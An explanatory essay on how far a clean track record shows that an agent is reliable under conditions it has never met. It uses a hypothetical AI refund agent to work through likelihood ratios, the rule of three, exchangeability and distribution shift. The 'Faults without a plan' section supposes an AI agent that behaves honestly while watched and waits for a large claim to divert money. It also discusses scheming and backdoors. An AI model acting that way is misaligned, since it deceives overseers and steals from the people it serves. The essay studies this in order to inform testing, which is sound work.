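# What a Clean Record Says About Untested Conditions

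## What is a context-triggered slip?

A context-triggered slip is misbehavior that an agent, whether a person, a machine or an AI system, commits only under particular conditions. Without those conditions, the agent behaves well and its record stays clean, however long it grows. The worth of such a record matters to anyone who makes decisions about new work based on past work, such as an employer promoting a bookkeeper or a company giving an AI system a larger budget.

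Suppose a company has put an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, in charge of supplier refunds. The agent reads each claim, compares it with the invoice and releases the money. It has handled 500 refunds without error, all under $1,000. But because of a fault nobody knows about, it would release any refund above $100,000 without checking the invoice. Next month the company plans to move it to the large accounts.

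### The vocabulary

A **slip** is one instance of the misbehavior in question. Here, each payment that the agent releases unchecked is a slip, even if the supplier's claim turns out to be honest. A **condition** is any feature of a situation that may affect conduct, such as the topic, the available tools, the pressure or the stakes. The size of the refund, the currency and an impatient email from the supplier are all conditions. A **trigger** is a condition, or a combination of conditions, under which the agent slips, though not necessarily every time, and without which it never slips. Here the trigger is a refund above $100,000. If the agent slipped only on large refunds in the last week of a quarter, the trigger would be the combination of size and timing.

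Software engineers have worked with these ideas for decades. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a failure, which occurs when a system departs from correct service, from the fault that causes it. A fault can stay dormant until some input or circumstance activates it. In the refund case, the slip is the failure and the disposition to skip the check is the fault.

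In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) studied two years of customer-reported failures in an operating system of several million lines of code. They used the word "trigger" for whatever activates a dormant fault. Their triggers were broad classes of circumstance, such as a heavy workload, a restart after a crash or an unusual hardware configuration. They noted that some faults stay dormant throughout development and several years of use. They also warned against confusing the trigger with the symptom. If $150,000 goes missing, the loss is the symptom, and an investigator who looks only at the loss may never find the trigger, which is the size of the claim.

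A **clean record** is a series of observed tasks in which no slip occurred and the observer would have noticed one. The **observed conditions** are the conditions, with their frequencies, under which the agent built that record, in this case refunds below $1,000 and whatever else was typical of the small accounts. The **target conditions** are the conditions, with their frequencies, in which the company will use the agent next. Any difference between the two is a **distribution shift**. It can be a difference in frequencies alone, as when one in twenty past refunds was in euros but half of future ones will be. It can also be a condition that never occurred before, such as the agent's first six-figure claim.

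These definitions need frequencies because the same agent can look reliable to one user and unreliable to another. Reliability engineers call the list of demands on a system, together with how often each occurs, its operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the idea to language models and cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two sets substantially changed the reliability that the evaluators inferred. They had made up the mixes for illustration, so the result shows how sensitive the figure is to the mix but doesn't establish what any real user would experience.

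### Diffuse and triggered faults

A **diffuse fault** is a tendency to slip at about the same rate in all conditions. If the refund agent skipped the invoice check on one claim in a hundred, whatever the amount, five hundred small refunds would contain about five slips. From these, the company would learn that the agent has a fault and roughly how often to expect it on the large accounts. Any sufficiently large set of tasks can therefore be used to detect a diffuse fault and estimate its rate.

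A **triggered fault** is a tendency to slip only when a trigger is present. The slip rate that an observer should expect in a record then depends on two numbers. Let *q* be the share of tasks in which the trigger is present, and *r* the rate at which the agent slips when it is. On all other tasks the rate is zero by definition, so

expected slip rate = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q* × *r*.

In the 500 refunds *q* is 0, so the product is 0 whatever the value of *r*. An agent that mishandles every large refund and one that mishandles a tenth of them would both score zero. The agent makes no such errors on small refunds, so the zero is not a small rate hidden by luck, and the company would get the same result if it measured small refunds for another ten years. The mistake is to treat zero as the agent's slip rate on refunds in general.

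Most real faults probably fall between these two types, with a low rate in ordinary conditions and a higher rate in certain others. But sharply triggered faults do occur. Experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) have produced them in language models.

### Rare triggers and absent ones

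A trigger that is rare in the record is different from one that is missing from it. Suppose instead that two of the 500 refunds were above $100,000, and that the agent skips the check on half of such refunds. The chance that it handled both correctly is one in four, so a clean record would not be very surprising. The record would still be slightly informative, because the agent met its trigger twice and could have slipped. A clean record over more of the same work would be more informative, since ten times as many refunds from the same mix would include about twenty large ones, and the chance of getting through all twenty without a slip is less than one in a million.

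The original example includes no large refunds, and collecting more refunds from the same mix would not add any. The fault will therefore not show, however many small refunds the company collects.

The confusion is tempting because a trigger may be missing from a record for different reasons. If one claim in a thousand is large, and claims reach the agent at random, a run of 500 claims will contain no large ones about 61% of the time. A longer run makes this less likely, and a run of 5,000 will contain none less than 1% of the time. But if the company's software sends every claim above $1,000 to a human clerk, no run will contain one, however long it is. After 500 refunds, the two records can be identical line by line. To tell them apart, someone has to find out how the claims were reaching the agent, which a list of results doesn't show.

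### The likelihood ratio

How much a clean record should change someone's mind depends on the **likelihood ratio**, which is how probable the evidence is on one hypothesis divided by how probable it is on another. If the ratio is well above 1, the evidence favors the first hypothesis, and if it is 1, the evidence favors neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), likelihood ratios carry the whole import of the evidence in the standard probabilistic account. The comparison otherwise depends only on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

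The evidence is the agent's record of 500 small refunds with no slips. A sound agent would produce this record with probability 1. If the agent instead has a diffuse fault and skips the check on 1% of claims, independently of one another, the probability is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. The record is therefore about 150 times as probable from a sound agent as from one with that fault (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.0066), and a manager who was worried about the diffuse fault can reasonably stop worrying.

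If an agent has the fault that shows only above $100,000, the probability of seeing no slip in 500 small refunds is 1, the same as for a sound agent, so the ratio is also 1. If a manager has narrowed the possibilities to these two agents and began by giving the fault one chance in ten, the manager should still give it one chance in ten after 500 clean refunds.

The two hypotheses are still different. According to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, two hypotheses differ in empirical content when there are possible conditions in which they assign different probabilities to an outcome. The sound agent and the faulty one meet this test because they would handle a $150,000 claim differently. The record does not contain any of the conditions in which they differ.

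A ratio of 1 is no cause for alarm either, because anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits a given body of evidence perfectly. For example, one could propose that the agent fails only on claims from suppliers with palindromic names. If no such supplier has yet filed a claim, the 500 refunds are not evidence against the idea. The 2004 entry points out that likelihoods cannot rule out such hypotheses, most of which are wildly implausible, and that only a judgment of prior plausibility can. A fault tied to large sums is much more plausible than one tied to palindromes. The reasons for thinking so must come from knowledge of the agent and the work, since the clean record fits both equally well.

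### Slips that nobody notices

The calculations above assume that the observer would have noticed any slip, as the definition of a clean record requires. This is a common simplifying assumption. An example in the 2004 entry, about waiting for an atomic nucleus to decay, assumes a detector that registers every real decay and no false ones.

Actual supervision is weaker. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signaled failures, which set off a warning, from unsignaled ones, which do not. Many of the refund agent's slips would be unsignaled, because an unchecked payment on an honest claim costs nobody anything and leads to no complaint. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, records of AI systems in use have a related weakness, because the feedback in them may be selective.

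The assumption that auditors catch every slip matters more for some faults than for others. If the company's auditors caught only half of all slips, an agent with the 1% diffuse fault would have about an 8% chance of producing 500 apparently clean refunds, and the likelihood ratio would drop from about 150 to about 12. For the fault tied to large refunds, the ratio would stay at 1 because there were no slips for the auditors to miss.

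### Faults without a plan

An agent can also keep a clean record on purpose. Suppose another refund agent aims to divert money to an outside account. It calculates that stealing $800 would get it shut down for very little gain, so it processes small claims honestly until a large one arrives. Its 500 refunds look just like those of the agent that skips the check, and a likelihood ratio computed from them cannot distinguish the two agents.

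The waiting agent needs abilities that the other does not. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey by a team led from Peking University, lists three abilities an AI system must have to deceive: perceiving the world and its own situation, planning, and carrying out the plan. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses scheming, in which a system uses strategic deception to subvert the evaluations and controls meant to keep it safe. The paper ties scheming to sufficient situational awareness, which roughly means that the system knows what it is and can tell when someone is testing it.

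A triggered fault requires none of this. The agent may have learned to skip the invoice check for large sums because, in its training examples, large sums moved only between branches of one company, where nobody checks invoices. Dubiński and colleagues similarly distinguish the faults in their experiments from a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a cue that an attacker builds into a model. The faults resemble backdoors, but the model picks them up incidentally from its training data. Even with a real backdoor, the plan may be entirely the attacker's. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a deceptive objective belongs to the human involved unless the model itself selects the misleading behavior for its expected effect.

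Behavior alone is often a poor guide to which kind of agent one has. *AI Deception* cautions that inconsistent performance after a distribution shift is not necessarily deception. One of the observable signs of strategy it proposes is that the misleading behavior becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system. The agent with the triggered fault would skip the check on a $150,000 claim whether or not it stood to gain, while the waiting agent would have no reason to act if the money could not reach its account.

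An agent with a triggered fault will slip as readily in front of an auditor as it does alone, unless observation happens to change its behavior without any plan on its part. For instance, test claims might share a layout that the agent learned to associate with careful checking. Otherwise, a staged claim for $150,000 can expose the fault, whereas the waiting agent may recognize that the claim is staged and check the invoice.

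## What does a clean record show about a fault that appears only under certain conditions?

A clean record sets a ceiling on how often an agent slips in the conditions under which it built that record. Suppose the refund agent slips on small refunds at some unknown rate *p*, independently from one refund to the next. Its chance of getting through *n* of them without a slip is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* makes that chance tiny, so a long clean run counts against high values of *p*. If an observer rules out every rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time, the highest rate that survives is the solution of

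(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

By the **rule of three**, after *n* independent clean tasks we can be 95% confident that the slip rate under the observed conditions is below about 3/*n*. For 500 clean refunds, that limit is 0.6%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

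Short records leave the ceiling high. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the ceilings ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. The blog post *Surgery past performance is no guarantee* (2008) describes a study of hospitals that had gone three years without a death in certain operations. The following year, their death rates were no different from those of other hospitals, except for the removal of part of the pancreas, where they were higher. A hospital that does 20 such operations a year without a death has a record of only 60 after three years, which gives a ceiling of 5%.

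The 95% describes how the method performs over repeated use, not the probability that this agent's rate is below 0.6%. That probability also depends on which rates were plausible beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reworked one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, in which 167 patients receive a new X-ray contrast agent with no serious reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives almost the same limit, but other priors that statisticians also use to express ignorance can put it as close to zero as one likes. A prior based on experience with the older agent, which harmed about 15 in 10,000 patients, gives a limit of 0.11%.

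The rule of three gives an upper limit on an error rate, and treating that limit as an estimate can understate a danger, even though it seems cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate below 0.023%. If her parents had used that figure as the actual rate, they would have given her less than a 2% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues preferred an estimate about a third as high, which made the chance about 5%.

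If a fault needs a trigger, the rule limits only the product *q* × *r*, where *q* is the share of tasks with the trigger and *r* is the share of those tasks on which the agent slips. Even if the product is below 0.6%, the agent could slip every time the trigger is present, as long as fewer than 6 tasks in 1,000 contain it.

### How low a rate can testing establish?

Some machines have to meet far stricter limits than a refund agent. Civil aviation demands fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of certain flight systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what failure-free testing could contribute to such a claim. For an observer who starts out with no useful opinion about the failure rate, they showed that after *t₀* hours without a failure the chance of surviving a further *t* hours is

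*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

If *t* equals *t₀*, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years.

An observer who already trusts the program can reach a strong conclusion sooner, but most of that conclusion comes from the trust. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours but is tested for only 1,000. Under one prior belief that would let the program meet this requirement after a clean test, its chance of surviving a million hours was already 46% before the test, and the 1,000 clean hours added four percentage points.

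NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a different method. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated the expected wait for the first failure of a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. The wait is over 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000.

They also showed how a clean test can support a false assumption. Engineers sometimes run several separately written versions of a program and let them vote, hoping that no two will fail on the same input. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if joint failures come once in ten million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would still have about a 92% chance of showing none. An engineer who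 took that result as proof of independence would overestimate the average time between joint failures by a factor of 1,000.

Slow systems are an exception. According to Butler and Finelli, a system that receives one input a month needs an expected 16 days of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They set such systems aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Office work is much closer to the slow case, and a company could test a refund agent on a million invented small claims fairly cheaply.

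Littlewood and Strigini judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their basic message was still valid after two decades. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers could be trusted. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They said they would now put more weight on how much confidence a reliability claim deserves, given the doubts about its evidence and assumptions. In their view, good engineering practice is evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a system has no faults, and not for any particular failure rate.

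The calculations in both papers assume that the tests resemble real use. Even under that generous assumption, years of testing are not enough. If a fault's trigger never occurs during testing, the assumption is false, and a longer test without the trigger would not reveal the fault either.

### Three explanations of one record

Consider a manager who thinks the refund agent is 90% likely to be sound. The manager gives 5% to a diffuse fault that causes a slip on 1% of all tasks, and 5% to a triggered fault whose trigger, a refund above $100,000, is absent from the record. The agent then handles 500 small refunds without a slip. By Bayes' rule, the manager multiplies each starting probability by the probability of that record under the hypothesis:

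- Sound: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90
- Diffuse fault: 0.05 × 0.99^500 ≈ 0.00033
- Triggered fault: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

These add up to about 0.9503, and dividing each by the total gives the new probabilities. The same steps work for a record of any length.

| Clean small refunds | Sound | Diffuse fault | Triggered fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 92.9% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 94.7% | 0.035% | 5.3% |
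| 5,000 | 94.7% | practically 0 | 5.3% |
| 500,000 | 94.7% | practically 0 | 5.3% |

The clean record nearly halves the chance that the agent has a fault of either type, from 10% to 5.3%, but almost all of that reduction comes from the first 500 of the 500,000 refunds.

The triggered fault has become slightly more probable, although the record contains no evidence of it. The diffuse fault has been ruled out, and its 5% is split between the two remaining hypotheses in proportion to their earlier probabilities. The odds between those two are still 18 to 1 in favor of soundness.

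The manager's prediction now depends on the size of the next refund. If it is small, the chance of a slip is about 1 in 290,000, because only the diffuse fault could cause one. If it is above $100,000, the chance is about 1 in 19, assuming that an agent with the triggered fault always slips on refunds that large. The first number applies only to small refunds, so it can't justify moving the agent to the large accounts.

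The 1 in 19 comes almost entirely from the manager's starting opinion. A manager who had given the triggered fault 1% instead of 5%, and soundness 94%, would end at about 1 in 95, and the record could not show which manager was right. Winkler and colleagues observed that the choice of prior matters especially when there are no events to count or when the data cannot separate several unknowns. Both problems apply to the refund record, which contains no slips and gives no way to learn *r*.

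### When the trigger is rare

Observing more tasks makes a clean record stronger evidence against the fault if the trigger turns up occasionally. Suppose 1 in 10,000 observed tasks is a refund above $100,000, and a faulty agent gets every one wrong. The faulty agent has a 0.9999^*n* probability of keeping a clean record over *n* tasks. A sound agent has a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio of faulty to sound is also 0.9999^*n*.

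After 500 tasks the ratio is 0.95, so the manager's odds barely change, from 18 to 1 to about 19 to 1. After 30,000 tasks the ratio is 0.05 and the odds are about 360 to 1. The 0.05 matches the rule of three, because 3/30,000 is 1 in 10,000.

More generally, it takes about 3/(*q* × *r*) clean tasks to bring the ratio down to 0.05. If the faulty agent slips on only half of the large refunds, the number of tasks doubles to 60,000. If the trigger occurs once in a million tasks and always causes a slip, the number is three million. Faults this rare exist in practice. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

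A record that lists only totals also can't distinguish a diffuse fault from a triggered one. A diffuse fault that causes a slip on 1 task in 10,000 would produce a clean run of 30,000 tasks with the same probability as the triggered fault. The expected error rates of the two faults differ only when the mix of refunds changes.

Among 30,000 refunds the manager should expect about three large ones, and the ratio of 0.05 is the chance that there were none. The manager could look up the amounts to find out. If the faulty agent always mishandles large refunds, a single large refund handled correctly rules out that fault, wherever it appears in the record. Checking what the record contains can therefore be more useful than adding to it, at least when someone has already guessed what might trigger the fault.

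### Why variety can matter more than volume

Usually nobody knows what the trigger might be. It could be the size of the refund, a foreign currency, a new supplier or the last week of a quarter. Each of these is a kind of condition, and a kind is bad if it sets off a slip. The manager has seen *k* kinds, all clean, and wants to know the chance that the next kind is bad.

The simplest answer assumes that the kinds are **exchangeable**, meaning that any two sequences with the same number of good and bad kinds are equally probable. For example, "good, good, bad" is as probable as "bad, good, good". The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone who treats an endless sequence as exchangeable is reasoning as if each item were an independent draw with the same unknown chance of being bad. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian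 statistics*, stress that this describes how the person uses information, not the physical process behind the draws.

Let θ be the unknown share of bad kinds, with a uniform prior, so that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The probability of *k* clean kinds in a row is the average of (1 − θ)^*k* over all values of θ, which is 1/(*k* + 1). The probability of *k* clean kinds followed by a bad one is the average of θ(1 − θ)^*k*, which is 1/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next kind is bad:

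1/(*k* + 2).

Littlewood and Strigini applied the counterpart of this formula to a method of building software that had succeeded *n* times out of *n*. The chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so a method that has succeeded eight times out of eight still has a 10% chance of failing on the next project.

The formula does not include the number of tasks. After 500 refunds of a single kind, the chance that the next kind is bad is 1/3, and it is still 1/3 after 500,000. If the 500 refunds are spread over 50 kinds, the chance falls to 1/52.

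This calculation treats a kind of task as good once the agent has handled it without a slip. That underestimates the risk if a bad kind causes slips only some of the time. With ten tasks per kind, an agent that slips on a tenth of the tasks in a bad kind would get through all ten about 35% of the time. The table gives the chance that the next kind is bad after 500 clean tasks, with and without allowing for intermittent slips.

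| Spread of the 500 clean tasks | A bad kind always causes a slip | A bad kind causes a slip in 1 task in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kind, 500 tasks | 33% | 33% |
| 10 kinds, 50 tasks each | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| 50 kinds, 10 tasks each | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 500 kinds, 1 task each | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Greater variety lowers the chance in both columns, though by less in the second. Going from 50 kinds to 500 cuts it by a factor of about ten if bad kinds always show the fault, but only by about a third if they seldom do.

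The percentages are too pessimistic for most real agents. A uniform prior gives the first kind a 50% chance of being bad before any evidence. It also assigns no probability to the agent having no bad kinds, which is what Littlewood and Strigini meant by "perfection". Suppose the manager gives that possibility 90% and keeps the uniform prior for the other 10%. The chance that the next kind is bad then starts at 5%. If bad kinds always cause a slip, it falls to 1.8% after one clean kind and to 0.08% after ten.

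A single clean kind has cut the chance from 5% to 1.8%, whereas in the earlier calculation 500 small refunds left it at 5.3%. The results differ because the manager made different assumptions. Under exchangeability, good conduct in one kind is evidence that bad kinds are scarce, so it counts in favor of every other kind. The earlier hypothesis was a specific fault confined to large refunds, so small refunds gave no evidence about it. Whether the manager can rely on the 1.8% figure depends on whether the kinds really are exchangeable.

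### When kinds are not exchangeable

Kinds can be exchangeable without being alike. The blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) criticizes the statistician Oscar Kempthorne for confusing exchangeable with identical. For example, a manager may know that foreign-currency refunds and weekend refunds differ in many ways and still have no reason to think one more likely to be bad than the other.

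But the manager does need to know something about the situation. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger, 2016) contrasts de Finetti's view of exchangeability with the early work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought rationality required exchangeability as the default for anyone with no evidence about the order. De Finetti considered it a personal judgment about the structure of the situation, which presupposes some knowledge of that structure. On his view, only people who make that judgment have to accept 1/(*k* + 2).

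For the refund agent, there are good reasons to reject the assumption that the order of testing carries no information. The company started with small refunds and held back the large ones because mistakes on large refunds cost more. Large refunds may also differ in other ways, such as having more documents, unusual payment terms and suppliers who argue. The order would carry no information if the company had drawn the kinds of case at random from everything the agent might face, but it usually starts with those that are convenient or safe to test.

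Patterns are also a problem for exchangeability. In the blog post *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers twenty coin flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. Most people would expect the alternation to continue, but they would have no such expectation after a jumbled sequence with the same number of heads. Exchangeability requires the same prediction in both cases. Schwarz concludes that rational degrees of belief should not be exchangeable, because they should allow for the possibility that outcomes follow a rule. For example, if the agent works upward through bands of refund size, a fault that begins at some threshold would produce a run of good bands followed by only bad ones. That sequence is far more plausible than the same results in scrambled order.

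A more basic difficulty is how to count the kinds. Refunds below $1,000 could be one kind, or a manager could divide them by currency, weekday and supplier and claim several hundred. The formula would then give a much lower chance of trouble, though the agent had done nothing new. Combinations add to the difficulty, because ten conditions that are each either present or absent can occur in 1,024 combinations, and a trigger may need two or three of them at once. Littlewood and Strigini ran into the same problem when they considered using experience with one software product to evaluate another. They wrote that this would need a convincing measure of similarity and that none existed. The count *k* is only as reliable as the grounds for thinking that the agent's conduct could differ between the kinds but not within them.

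In a 1938 passage quoted in *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021), de Finetti described exchangeability as a limiting case in which the analogy between events is absolute. For weaker analogies he proposed **partial exchangeability**, under which tasks are exchangeable within a type but not across types. *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables* (Diaconis, 2022) gives the example of a yes-or-no outcome recorded for men and women, where the order of outcomes within each group carries no information. The observer then needs a joint prior over two rates, one for each group, and data on one group can inform the estimate for the other only through that prior.

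For refunds, the two rates are the agent's slip rates on small refunds and on large ones. If the manager is certain that the rates are equal, 500 small refunds are as informative about large ones as 500 large refunds would be. If the manager considers the rates unrelated, small refunds are no evidence about large ones.

Suppose the manager gives each of these possibilities 50% and, for simplicity, puts uniform priors on the rates. After 500 clean small refunds, the chance of a slip on the first large one is 1/502 if there is a common rate and 1/2 if the rates are unrelated, which averages to about 25%. Five million clean small refunds would leave it at about 25%, because a clean run of small refunds is equally probable under either assumption and so cannot show whether the analogy holds. One clean large refund would raise the probability of a common rate from 50% to about 67% and lower the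 chance of a slip on the second large refund to 11%. Priors that favored low slip rates would lower all these figures, but small refunds still could not test the analogy.

Once there are many large refunds on record, the small ones hardly matter for judging large ones. Fortini and Petrone show that as a group's own record grows without limit, observations from a related group stop adding information. The analogy between small and large refunds therefore has the most influence just before the first large refund, when nobody has been able to check it.

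### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

In philosophy of science, the general version of the claim that variety counts is that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly (Claveau and Grenier 2019, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*). Claveau and Grenier recount that some scholars in the early 1990s claimed to have proved this formally. Bovens and Hartmann then published a model, in 2002 and 2003, in which more varied evidence sometimes confirms a hypothesis less strongly.

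Bovens and Hartmann's exception is that repetition can be worth more than variety when the main worry is whether the instrument works. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or produces its reports at random. A random one is unlikely to give the same answer ten times running, so ten matching reports from one instrument are evidence that it works. Single reports from ten different instruments don't provide that evidence about any one of them.

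A company that relies on an auditor to catch mistakes has an instrument of this sort. An auditor who decided refunds by tossing a coin would not approve 500 in a row. A bad auditor is more likely to approve everything, and a long run of approvals from that auditor proves nothing about the agent or the auditor. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, modeled unreliable sources this way, as systematically biased instead of random, and the thesis held again, though not completely. When Claveau allowed for degrees of independence between sources, more independence did not always bring stronger confirmation.

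Osimani and Landes then modelled both kinds of error in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023). Even their reliable instruments make occasional random mistakes, and their unreliable ones are biased to varying degrees. The thesis fails here too, but over a considerably smaller range of cases than in the earlier models. Osimani and Landes find that it holds in most realistic cases, by which they mean those where the biased instruments are very biased. An auditor who approves everything is about as biased as an instrument can be, so a second auditor would probably be worth more to the company than another year of approvals from the first.

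These counterexamples depend on doubts about the source, so they do not affect the argument for varied conditions as long as the observer notices every slip. In practice, though, varying the conditions can make the observer less reliable. An auditor who has checked thousands of small domestic refunds may be poor at spotting a mistake in a large foreign one. As the company varies its tasks, some of the new clean results may come from conditions in which nobody could have recognized a slip.

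## How far does a record carry over when the mix of conditions changes?

Suppose the company gradually gives the refund agent harder work. Refunds in euros rise from 5% of its tasks to 25%, and it handles refunds above $100,000 for the first time.

| Condition | Past share | Future share | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in dollars | 95% | 73% | 0.77 |
| Small, in euros | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| Above $100,000 | 0% | 2% | none |

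If the manager knows both mixes, they can use the old record to calculate a limit on the slip rate in the new one. This assumes that the agent's slip rate in each condition stays the same. For each condition *c*, let *s*(*c*) be its share of the observed tasks, *t*(*c*) its share of the target tasks, and *r*(*c*) its slip rate. The target slip rate is the sum of *t*(*c*) × *r*(*c*) over all conditions, and the manager can split that sum into two parts.

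- **Conditions that occurred before.** Let *W* be the largest value of *t*(*c*)/*s*(*c*), which is the largest factor by which any observed condition becomes more common. Then *t*(*c*) is at most *W* × *s*(*c*), so this part of the sum is at most *W* times the sum of *s*(*c*) × *r*(*c*). That last sum is the observed slip rate.
- **Conditions that never occurred.** Here *r*(*c*) could be anything up to 1. This part is therefore at most *U*, the share of target tasks in conditions never observed.

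Adding the two parts gives

target slip rate ≤ *W* × observed slip rate + *U*.

In the new plan, *W* is 5 and *U* is 2%. By the rule of three, 500 clean refunds put the observed slip rate below 0.6%, so the target rate is below 5 × 0.6% + 2% = 5%. With 50,000 clean refunds, the observed rate is below 0.006%, but the bound is still 2.03%. More data from the old conditions cannot shrink *U*, which depends only on the company's plan and which conditions have occurred. If the company gave the agent only large refunds, *U* would be 100% and the bound would be useless.

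Nobody can improve this bound without further information, because an agent that slips on 12% of euro refunds and on every large refund would have an observed slip rate of 0.6% and a target rate of exactly 5%. If the agent also handled just 100 large refunds cleanly, *U* would drop to zero, *W* would rise to 6 because euro refunds would be a smaller share of the 600 tasks, and the bound would fall to 3%.

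In *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015), Germain, Habrard and colleagues proved a more general result for programs that decide by weighted majority vote. One version of it reduces to this bound when there is only one voter. They too assume the worst about the uncovered part of the target, because they found it "hardly conceivable" to estimate errors there without extra assumptions.

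### Covariate shift and overlap

The derivation assumes what statisticians call **covariate shift**, meaning that the mix of cases changes but the way outcomes depend on the case does not. An update to the agent's software could make this assumption false, and so could a coarse description of the conditions. Suppose past euro refunds came from German suppliers and future ones will come from Greek suppliers, whose invoices show tax differently. Both count as "small, in euros", but the agent's slip rate may differ between them.

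The obvious remedy is to describe conditions more finely, but that makes a second requirement, **overlap**, harder to meet. Overlap requires every target condition to have had some chance of occurring in the observed mix, so that *U* is zero. Strict overlap also requires *W* to be finite. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied the same tradeoff in research that compares treated and untreated people without a randomized trial. Researchers often add background variables to make the two groups comparable, but each addition makes overlap harder to satisfy.

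*W* can grow quickly when several conditions shift at once. Suppose ten independent yes-or-no conditions were each present in 40% of past refunds and will each be present in 60% of future ones. *W* is 1.5 for any one condition, but the combination of all ten becomes 1.5^10, or about 58, times as common. With 500 clean refunds, the bound is 0.9% if one condition shifts and about 35% if all ten do. With twenty such conditions, *W* is over 3,000 and the bound exceeds 100%.

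*W* can be infinite even when no target condition is strictly new. Suppose the logarithm of refund size follows a bell curve, and the new mix moves the whole curve up by one standard deviation. On that log scale, a refund three standard deviations above the old average becomes about 12 times as common, and a refund five standard deviations above it becomes about 90 times as common. The ratio keeps growing without limit as refunds get larger. According to *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), most theory in this area assumes that such ratios have an upper limit, which may not be true in practice.

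The manager can avoid this problem by choosing a cutoff and counting every refund beyond it as part of *U*. With a cutoff at three standard deviations, *W* is about 12 and 2.3% of future refunds lie beyond the cutoff, so 500 clean refunds give a bound of about 9.6%. With 50,000 clean refunds, the manager can use a higher cutoff, and the bound falls to about 0.3%. More data helps here because the old mix occasionally includes unusually large refunds.

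### Weighting the old results

A record with some slips can also be used to estimate the target rate. **Importance weighting** multiplies each past result by the factor for its condition before taking the average. If the agent had slipped on two of the 500 refunds, the raw rate would be 0.4%. The weighted rate would be 2% if both slips were in euros, since each would count five times, and about 0.3% if both were in dollars. When there is overlap, the weighted rate is correct on average for the new mix.

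For a clean record the weighted rate is zero whatever the weights, because there are no slips to multiply. The weights affect only the ceiling, as a method for testing AI systems illustrates. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next task produces a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. In a clean record every kind of failure is still unseen, so that chance is the slip rate.

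Their method imagines a gambler who bets that the slip rate is below some value *u*. In its simplest form, the gambler starts with $1 and multiplies it after each task by

1 + λ × (*u* − weighted result),

where λ is the stake and the weighted result is zero for a clean task. If the true rate is *u* or more, the game does not favor the gambler, whose chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. A tester who sees the gambler reach $20 can therefore reject *u* with 95% confidence, and can check after every task without spoiling the guarantee.

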